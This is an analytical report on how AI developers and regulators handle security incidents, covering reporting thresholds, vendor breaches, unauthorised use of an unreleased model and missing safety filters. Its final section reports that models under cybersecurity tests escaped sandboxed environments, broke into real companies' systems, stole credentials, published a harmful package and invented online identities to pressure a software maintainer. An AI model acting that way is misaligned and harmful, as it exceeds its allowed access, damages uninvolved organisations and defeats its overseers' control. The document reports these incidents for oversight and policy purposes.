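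Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report the theft. A Californian company might therefore have to report it to the AI Office in Brussels but not to California. Other laws could also apply, such as a 2023 SEC rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they have judged it material to investors. That rule protects shareholders, and a company may decide that a theft is not material to them.

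SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. If the thief succeeded because the developer had ignored its framework, the attorney general could still seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the theft, and a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising little in its framework.

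In the last case, an outside tester sets up a hacking test incorrectly, and the model enters the systems of a company that has no part in the test. Under the state laws, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The rule on deception exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but a hacking test is not necessarily one of these, so the rule might apply if the model had concealed what it was doing. However, the model would have to deceive the developer, and fooling the tester may not be enough. The behaviour would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A mistake in the tester's network settings meets none of these conditions.

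The EU code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, so the developer would probably have five days to report once it knew that its model was involved. Taking control of a server would probably be serious enough, but reading one restricted page might not be. None of the texts requires the tester to inform a regulator. The company whose systems the model entered may not know that an AI model was responsible, so the report depends on the tester telling the developer.

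| Case | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor uses an unreleased model without permission | No report | Probably no report; possibly a near miss |
| A thief copies weights from a cloud host | No report unless death or injury results | Report within 5 days |
| A tester's mistake lets a model into another company's systems | No report unless someone is injured or the model deceived its developer | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |

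The contractor's misuse is the only case that would probably not have to be reported to any regulator under these texts. Early notice could also do the most good in this case, because nothing has been lost yet and the developer can still close the account.

### What developers report on a schedule

Regulators also receive reports when nothing has gone wrong. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. New York's rule is similar, but the state's office must agree to any different schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential and must restrict which officials can read them.

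Neither act defines "internal use", and both exclude from "deploy" any access that a third party gets mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Giving labelling contractors or outside testers such access therefore does not count as deployment, but it is not clearly internal use either. A developer could read the rule narrowly and leave this access out of its summaries, although including it would better fit the acts' purpose.

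The EU code is more detailed. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a risk report called a Model Report. The report covers security measures, any available outside security reviews, and the access that outside testers received. A near miss can require the signatory to update the report. For its most capable models, the signatory updates the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

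The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's list of security measures. These include background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, a register of every device that stores those weights, and a review of who may access them at least every six months. Signatories also train people to recognise and report insider threats. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another if it explains in the Model Report how the replacement achieves the same objective.

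The AI Office therefore gets a regular account of how developers control some of their contractors, which the two states do not specifically require. But these measures mainly protect the weights. Under the code, a contractor who can only chat with an unreleased model may not need a background check, even if the model's answers could help someone plan an attack.

### The proposal to count people with access

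Delaney and colleagues tried to fill some of these gaps in their April 2026 guide to reporting on internal use. They argue that the two state laws leave developers too much discretion over what to report, and they offer a single format that would serve regulators in California, New York and the EU. Developers would use the format to assess whether a rogue insider or a misbehaving model would have the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm.

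The evidence on people's opportunity includes the rules for granting access and the approximate number of employees and contractors at each access level. The levels separate people who can only use a model from those who can fine-tune it or access its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Developers would also report how many people can use models with reduced safeguards, whether they log all interactions, and which actions need more than one person's approval.

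Developers would give regulators evidence on motive in the confidential annex on insider threats. This evidence would cover background checks for high-risk roles, how the developer identifies, reviews and responds to worrying behaviour, and the number of people flagged in each period, as far as employment and privacy law allows. Developers would also use the annex to report any security breaches and how they handled them.

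Delaney and colleagues want these reports every quarter, and within 14 days if a developer's previous argument that its internal use is safe no longer holds. The developer should also make that argument again after a significant and unforeseen security incident. If a developer leaves out a type of evidence, it should explain why, so regulators can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

| Information | Proposal by Delaney and colleagues | State laws | EU code |
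|---|---|---|---|
| Number of employees and contractors at each access level | Yes | No | No, though signatories limit who can reach unreleased weights |
| Number with access to reduced-safeguard models | Yes | No | No |
| Background checks | A summary for high-risk roles | Not specifically | A listed measure for people who might reach unreleased weights |
| Number of people flagged as possible insider risks | Yes, where lawful | No | No |
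| Usual interval | Three months | Three months, unless the schedule differs | Six months for the most capable models |

A regulator could spot a risk before anything went wrong if the reported numbers changed suddenly. If a developer reported that 200 employees and no contractors had access to a reduced-safeguard model in one quarter, and 200 employees and 4,000 contractors in the next, officials could ask who had screened the new people. The state laws would not require the developer to disclose that change. Reporting the count would also take little work, since a developer that practises least privilege should already have the figures.

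The numbers would still depend on the developer knowing who has access to its systems. Anthropic did not realise that the contractors on its human-feedback platforms had reduced-safeguard access, so it could have honestly left tens of thousands of people out of a report. The proposal also counts only employees and contractors, so it might leave out staff at a cloud host or testing firm who have equally deep access. Counting accounts as well as people, and checking the totals against login records, would probably catch some of these errors.

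Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the proposal go beyond the law and current industry practice, particularly on insider threats. They note that reports are useful only if regulators have the capacity to assess them. Their guide covers periodic reports rather than incident notices, so a quarterly count would supplement a quick report of a theft but not replace it.

### How serious an incident should be before a developer reports it

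California's Office of Emergency Services must submit the first anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed under SB 53 by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's office must do the same a year later. The EU code contains commitments by developers, not by the AI Office, and sets no date for publishing a count. Because of California's threshold, its count could be zero even if weights had been stolen several times and any number of accounts misused.

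A lower threshold would bring in more cases but could overwhelm regulators. Suppose five developers each reported 40 suspicions a week, or 10,400 a year in total. At two hours per report, handling them would take 20,800 hours a year, which is the work of about twelve full-time officials, and most of the reports would be false alarms. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. A unit of that size could manage the work, but a small state office probably could not.

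Developers face a similar problem in their own monitoring. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warned that developers might collect more data than they could handle and would have to balance false alarms against missed threats. A regulator would find it harder to judge an odd login, because it would not have the developer's logs or know who was supposed to be working that day.

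A low threshold would also put more details of unfixed weaknesses in government files. California's legislators found in SB 53 that incident reports might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. The EU's staged reports reduce this danger because the full analysis of causes can come later. A first notice could likewise state that a contractor had improper access, and for how long, without explaining how the access worked.

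O'Brien and colleagues also say that reputational, financial and legal risks could discourage developers from acting on an incident. Signatories of the EU code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which partly addresses these risks. Neither state act includes an equivalent statement, but both exempt the reports from public-records requests.

A high threshold avoids much of this trouble, but it also means regulators learn little from near misses. If five developers each found that a former contractor's account still worked, none would have to tell California or New York, and neither state would learn that the developers shared a problem. Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people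 report promptly. There are far fewer frontier AI companies, so their reports would be harder to anonymise, but they might still be more candid with a body that does not enforce the rules.

A workable compromise would require developers to report promptly any theft of weights or entry into another company's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt, and to submit quarterly counts of lesser incidents. Five developers would then send 20 sets of counts a year instead of 10,400 separate reports. Officials could ask for details when a number rose sharply, although they would learn of lesser incidents up to three months late.

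New York may be able to adopt something like this without a new law, because its office can consider further reporting requirements when it writes regulations. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers SB 53 should cover. That review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so California would probably need a new law to lower the threshold.

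## Late 2025 to spring 2026: breaches through data vendors and contractors

Between June 2025 and April 2026, outsiders obtained AI developers' material several times without breaking into a developer's own network. Most of the weak points were at suppliers that label data, recruit experts or analyse website traffic, but the longest-lasting failure was a setting at Anthropic that affected about 50,000 people.

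### Two warnings in 2025

In June 2025 the news site Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling vendors, kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. The reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. Some were instructions that a client had marked confidential, and others listed contractors' names and private email addresses. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped its users from sharing documents publicly. There is no public account of how long the files had been open or when Scale AI told its clients.

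Sharing files by link is convenient for a vendor that adds and removes thousands of contractors, because it does not have to manage their accounts. But the vendor cannot tell who is reading the files, or shut out one former contractor without changing the link for everyone. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so someone could have quietly changed the labelling instructions, altering the data that contractors produced and tampering with a model without using it.

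The Mixpanel breach involved a supplier with no role in training. Mixpanel analysed traffic on the website where customers manage their use of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), an attacker used deceptive text messages to get into Mixpanel's systems and exported a set of customer data. The data included names and email addresses, but no passwords or conversations. SiliconANGLE dates Mixpanel's discovery of the breach to 8 November 2025, and Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* dates it to 9 November. It is unknown how long the attacker had already had access.

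Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and handed over the affected data on 25 November. By then, OpenAI had waited at least 16 days to learn whose data the attacker had taken. It told them the next day, when it announced the breach and stopped using Mixpanel. A 72-hour notice clause would not necessarily have helped, because a vendor can meet it by announcing an investigation. The customer also needs a deadline for receiving the affected records, since it cannot warn anyone without them.

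OpenAI's announcement, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), originally described the affected people as API users. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API website. These users had received notice at the same time as the others.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

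The attack began with LiteLLM, an open-source component that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. In March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor confirmed the attack to its staff in an email on 31 March, according to WIRED reporting cited in LLMBase's *Meta Pauses Mercor Partnership After Data Breach Exposes AI Training Secrets* (2026). By 2 April it had confirmed the breach publicly. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected and brought in outside investigators.

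The malicious versions were available to install for 40 minutes, but the intruders may have been inside Mercor for much longer, because credentials stolen in that time would have kept working until somebody cancelled them.

It is also unclear what the intruders took, and Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the breach in early April. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed developers' training methods along with personal data, and mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The culprit was also uncertain. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* notes that the evidence pointed to a group called TeamPCP, although someone had claimed the theft under the name Lapsus$. The thief's identity matters to developers because a competitor is more likely to understand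 a training manual than a criminal who wants a ransom.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated whether the breach had exposed their training data. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) credits the news of the pause to WIRED. A pause is a blunt way to revoke access. It keeps new material away from a vendor whose systems may still be compromised, but it cannot recover what intruders already have, and experts paid by the hour lose work over a breach they did not cause. Meta could stop because it had other suppliers. A developer that depended on one vendor would have had to choose between delaying a model and sending more confidential material to a company that did not yet know what data it had lost.

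Contracts offer little protection against this kind of attack. A developer can use a flow-down clause to bind its vendor's suppliers, but most users of an open-source component have no contract with its maintainers and so cannot hold them to a notice period. Technical precautions are more promising. A company that waited 24 hours before installing any new version would have avoided these two, because they were gone in 40 minutes. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a sensible rule would let someone approve those individually.

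A vendor can also limit the damage by keeping each client's projects in separate systems with separate credentials. If the intruders at Mercor reached several developers' material, that separation was missing or failed.

### Two accounts of the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave selected companies access, Bloomberg reported that people outside those companies were using it.

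According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg based its account on documents and a person familiar with the matter. A small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. The group supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration was good evidence that the access was real and still open, but readers had only the source's word for what the group had done with the model in the previous two weeks.

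Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the group collected information about unreleased models and had help from someone working at one of Anthropic's contractors. It also mentions misuse of shared accounts and keys belonging to security-testing vendors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group may have been able to reach other unreleased Anthropic models too, and links the access to knowledge from an earlier data breach. The obvious candidate is the breach at Mercor, an Anthropic supplier, three weeks before. If so, a theft that looked like a loss of training secrets also helped someone find a way to a restricted model.

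An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went further (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

On 14 August, Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, the second in a series of public assessments of the dangers of its models. The report covers the model misuse that an outside tip had exposed in April. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key. This route was open for several weeks and led to Mythos Preview for about two of them. The Next Web reports that nobody reached model weights, customer data or the company's core networks. According to ai.rud.is's security analysis of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the contractors'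 access ran through the vendor environment rather than the interface that paying customers use.

| | Press accounts based on Bloomberg | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A small forum group, with help from a contractor's worker | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Means of access | Vendors' shared accounts and keys, with some guesswork | A key obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform |
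| Where it happened | A vendor environment | A vendor environment |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From 7 April until at least shortly before 21 April | About two weeks |
| Other models | Possibly other unreleased models | Yes, within an access path open for several weeks |
| How it came to light | A source went to Bloomberg | An outside tip in April |

The timing is the best reason to think both accounts describe the same event. Two weeks is almost exactly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Bloomberg's story, and the outside tip could have been Bloomberg's request for comment. Both accounts also involve a vendor environment and more than one model.

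The accounts of who was involved are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg described a forum group, while Anthropic described a few contractors at labelling vendors, and labelling is different work from security testing. A contractor may have obtained the key and shared it with the forum, in which case Bloomberg described the users and Anthropic described the source of the leak. Press reports may also have got the vendors' details wrong. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the Risk Report's incident with the forum group, so the match remains an inference, though a fairly strong one. If the events were separate, that would be worse for Anthropic, because two groups would have been using its most restricted model in the same month without its knowledge.

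### Ninety minutes to respond, two weeks to notice

Anthropic responded quickly, containing the incident within 90 minutes and closing the route the same day. But the contractors could already have used Mythos Preview for two weeks, more than 200 times as long as the response took. Halving the response time would hardly have reduced the total exposure, but detecting the misuse on the first day would have cut it by more than 90%.

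In the Risk Report, Anthropic counts an attempt at distillation as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model's performance on dangerous tasks, according to ai.rud.is. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 30 an hour, which a program with a working key could easily do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) was most worried about distillation. Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' use and judged the risk of help with biological weapons to be low. There is no public sign that anyone used the access to copy the model.

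Some of the failures involved basic controls. RAND forbids shared accounts even at SL1, its lowest security level. If Hackread is right about the shared accounts, Anthropic's vendors did not meet that standard. Least privilege also failed. A key for labelling work should have opened only the models in the assigned project, so that a contractor who obtained it gained no new access. Nobody at Anthropic or its vendors seems to have noticed contractors using a model that their work did not require, although comparing each key's activity with its project would have revealed it.

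Because the vendor environment was separate from the rest of Anthropic's systems, the contractors could use the models but could not copy the weights or read customers' data. The tip also reached someone who acted on it at once, which is the part of incident reporting that depends most on people.

### Eleven months without biology filters

The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview found it running without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, because Anthropic had never run those filters on its human-feedback platforms.

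A software flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use switched off both the filters and their records. Traffic from the platforms carried this flag from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Anthropic's software in effect treated tens of thousands of vendors' workers as Anthropic staff.

The filters had been off since the first day, so there was no change that could have set off an alarm. Engineers who watch for a sudden fall in blocked requests will not notice a count that has always been zero, especially if the software does not record it. If Anthropic had tested every platform daily with a question that the filters should block, an answer would have exposed the fault within a day of the launch.

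Many vendors also had no process for screening workers that could stop even CB-1 threat actors, Anthropic's term for the less capable of the attackers it plans for. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

With so many people, better screening would have helped only up to a point, as with Meta's LLaMA. If one applicant in 100,000 would misuse the access, a pool of 50,000 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such person. Screening that caught half of such people would reduce that chance to about 22%. Filters protect against everyone in the pool, including the people whom screening misses.

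Red-teamers need a reduced-safeguard model, but most of the 50,000 were not doing that work. It is safer to leave the filters on by default and exempt named people for a particular project, with logging that no exemption can turn off.

### What Anthropic's review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had typed on the platforms and flag transcripts with harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the review covered every human message from the period, while ai.rud.is reports that it covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained. These accounts match only if Anthropic had retained every transcript.

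Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 of the roughly 133 million exchanges.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations were potentially *dual-use*, meaning the same information could serve legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated interaction over weeks.

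This is solid evidence against widespread misuse. If the review had a 50% chance of catching each person who misused the platforms, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3% if there were five and 50% if there was only one. Biological weapons are unusual because one capable person may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the review provides the weakest evidence about one careful person.

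Staff also read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, although Anthropic itself said a red-teaming job was a plausible way in for a malicious person. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts to get help, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 57% chance of including at least one. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people some days. At least some of the 378 probably came from vendors' workers, because the count had already excluded 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) instead describes the red-teamers as internal teams, which would make the unread transcripts less worrying.

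The shortness of the conversations is only partly reassuring. Contractors averaged 2,660 exchanges each, or about eight a day over eleven months, so many of them had the repeated contact that Anthropic considers necessary, even if they spread it over separate conversations. A careful person could have asked a series of innocent-looking questions on different days. Elsewhere in the same Risk Report, Anthropic justifies keeping customers' data for 30 days by saying that a weapons project may not show up in any single request. Sonnet 5 could have missed that pattern if it judged each transcript separately, as the published figures suggest. A better test would be to group the transcripts by contractor and review each person's questions together.

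Thezvi also disputes the premise about repeated interaction. Someone planning an attack might be stuck on one problem, and a single good answer could then matter a great deal. Anthropic's argument fits a beginner who needs guidance at every stage better than it fits a trained person with one obstacle left.

"Very unlikely" still seems a fair judgement of what happened, although the review alone does not prove it. Very few people want to build such weapons, and they face practical obstacles that a chatbot cannot remove. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have known that the filters were off, so a would-be attacker had no particular reason to seek work at a labelling vendor. For most of the eleven months, the models were also less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had introduced the filters as a precaution.

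### A corrected risk rating

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the filters had been off for about nine months. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its rating for that period to low.

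In the Risk Report, Anthropic also raised a separate rating from "very low" to "low", for the danger that a model itself acts against people's interests. Anthropic made that change because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

The correction is less precise than it may appear because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic does not strictly define the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". The correction was needed because the February assessment omitted a place where the filters were not running, so even a careful analysis of the filters could reach the wrong answer. NIST's advice to begin with an accurate inventory of suppliers applies here too. A developer needs to list every route to a model and the safeguards that are supposed to run on each, and to test whether they do.

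Contractors were probably best placed to notice. Anyone who worked on several platforms might have seen a model answer biological questions at work that its public version refused. But a contractor could easily have assumed this was intentional, and as of the summer Anthropic had no published channel designed for such reports.

### Who noticed, and when

| Incident | How someone found it | How long the access was open | Who learned of it, and when |
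|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's documents | Journalists opened them | Unknown | The public, in June 2025 |
| Mixpanel | Mixpanel discovered it on 8 or 9 November 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI received the affected data on 25 November; users and the public heard on 26 November |
| Mercor | Unknown | Unknown; the malicious component was available for about 40 minutes | Mercor's staff on 31 March 2026; the public by 2 April |
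| Mythos Preview, in Bloomberg's account | A source went to Bloomberg | About two weeks | The public on 21 April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, in the Risk Report | An outside tip | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview | Anthropic in April 2026; the public on 14 August |
| Missing biology filters | Anthropic discovered it after its February report | Eleven months | The public on 14 August 2026 |

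The filter gap is the only one of these incidents that a developer is known to have found itself, and it took the longest to find. In the other cases, the developer relied on a vendor, a journalist or someone with a tip. This is partly unavoidable, since a developer cannot monitor Mixpanel's network. But Anthropic ran the models that the contractors misused, so it was in a better position than anyone to see which keys were being used to call them.

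Once they knew of a problem, the companies mostly acted quickly. Scale AI closed its files, OpenAI dropped a supplier, Meta suspended one, and Anthropic cut off the contractors in an hour and a half. Of the controls in these cases, revoking access has the best record, and it is relatively easy to prepare for because a company can rehearse it. Disclosure was much slower when no journalist was involved. The public waited about four months to hear about the filters. That delay was defensible while Anthropic repaired the fault and reviewed the transcripts, but it is harder to justify for the whole period.

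### The likelihood of other gaps

Anthropic concluded from its discovery that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is consistent with its view that the missing filters did no harm, since a safeguard that was missing unnoticed is good reason to check others even if no harm resulted.

The same Risk Report describes other controls that had failed without anyone noticing. Filters meant to keep a set of research transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic had also believed more than once that it had stopped a model's private reasoning from influencing its training scores, only to find further leaks. Neither case involved a vendor, but in both Anthropic relied on a safeguard without checking often enough that it worked. Thezvi therefore thinks that someone who gets past Anthropic's filters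 may well have found a route where the filters do not run, rather than a way to trick them.

The number of such gaps open at any time depends on how often they arise and how long they last. Suppose a developer accidentally creates two a year. If each goes unnoticed for eleven months, an average of 1.8 will be open at any time. If daily tests catch each one within a day, the average falls to about 0.005. The developer can therefore reduce its exposure several hundredfold while making just as many mistakes. The tests work only on routes the developer knows about, so the inventory is again the first priority.

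The harm from a past gap is also a poor guide to the harm from the next one. Models are becoming more capable, so a filter that fails in 2027 may expose a more dangerous model than the 2025 failure did. Anthropic has also now described the weakness publicly, which gives a malicious person more reason to look for work at a labelling vendor.

Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly to prompt other developers, who use similar platforms and in some cases the same vendors, to look for the same ones. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have checked and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never looked. Comparing companies by the number of failures they admit would reward those that kept failures private or never looked for them.

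Thezvi considers the number of mistakes in the Risk Report no worse than expected, if the ones Anthropic disclosed are representative. Outsiders cannot tell whether they are, because Anthropic chose what to include and redacted parts of the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review but had not done so when Anthropic published the report.

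## Summer and autumn 2026: incidents during testing, and who was told when

Until the spring of 2026, most known incidents involved people who had obtained or misused access to a developer's material. That summer, developers learned that models under test had broken into other companies' systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion without saying who was responsible. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had been taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They also compromised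 parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Two days after the joint statement, Anthropic began checking its own test records.

### An environment that was supposed to be sealed

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In its *capture-the-flag* tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find hidden information. The tests use models with reduced safeguards, so they are safe only if the models cannot attack real systems. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from Irregular's environment and broke into real organisations' systems.

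Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have been able to reach the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

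Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a misconfiguration, meaning that someone set the environment up wrongly, and to a misunderstanding with Irregular, meaning that the two companies expected different things from it. Neither company's account sets out what they had agreed. Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, because real attackers use the internet, so an open connection may not have looked wrong to its engineers. Either company could have found the problem by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment.

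The fictional company's name was a separate mistake. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real organisation, but it missed a little-known website. Irregular points out that the model's instructions included the internal addresses of the intended target. Anthropic notes that its prompt did not limit where Claude could look.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, would have had about a 6% chance of opening any of the six. Irregular says such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools help little because they flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests.

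These difficulties affect anyone reading transcripts, but a sealed environment should send nothing to the internet, so a single outgoing connection would have been enough to raise an alarm. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at IAPS, called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The alarm would have worked only if the people monitoring the network knew the environment was supposed to be sealed.

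### How the news spread

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, but cannot reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved too |
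| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation that its Gemini model was involved |

Anthropic began its review because another company had made a public disclosure. It presented the review as proactive, which is fair in one respect, since neither of the two organisations it first reached had noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) in turn learned from Irregular that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a test's fictional target. The model had also found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident eight days earlier without knowing about this one.

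The four days between 23 and 27 July are harder to explain. Anthropic had stopped its own tests, but Irregular did not yet know that its environment was open, and other developers' models could have been running in it. There is no sign that any of them attacked anyone then. Anthropic may have wanted to be sure of its facts first, but it could have warned Irregular that something seemed wrong with the network before it was sure.

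Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, so Google apparently knew roughly seven weeks before the public did.

### Whether it was a single issue

Irregular maintains in its August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that every disclosure after Anthropic's concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. That fits OpenAI's case and the four runs of Opus 4.7, all of which involved the clash of names. It does not fit the rest of Anthropic's July disclosure, whose three incidents each involved a different scenario. Google's case is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's claim, because Gemini entered three companies' systems, while Irregular mentions only the website with the shared name and one other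 with a similar name.

Irregular may have meant only that its other clients had run into the same problem as in the first of the three incidents Anthropic described. Irregular's post is mostly about that incident and includes little about the other two. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also notes that the company gave few details of its fixes.

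Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation came five weeks after the post. A reader in August could easily have concluded that every affected developer had already come forward. Later in the post, Irregular refers more accurately to letting "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures.

Constantin accepts that the incidents trace back to a single issue, a badly configured environment, and argues that this makes them a problem of supplier management. In Constantin's view, the incidents would have shown what models can do if four companies had lost control of four models. In July, Anthropic similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training.

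By September, Anthropic had partly changed its mind, conceding that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to the real world.

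The open connection therefore explains how the models reached the internet, but only part of what they did there. A common cause at one vendor is a good reason to fix that vendor's environment, but it doesn't relieve developers of responsibility for their own models' behaviour.

### The UK institute's own alarm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected a separate incident in its own test systems without outside help. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. Within about an hour they had ended the tests and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes.

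AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, giving them internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

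AISI's rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) is not comparable with the far lower rate in Anthropic's review. Every AISI run had internet access, while many of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review may never have been connected. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means.

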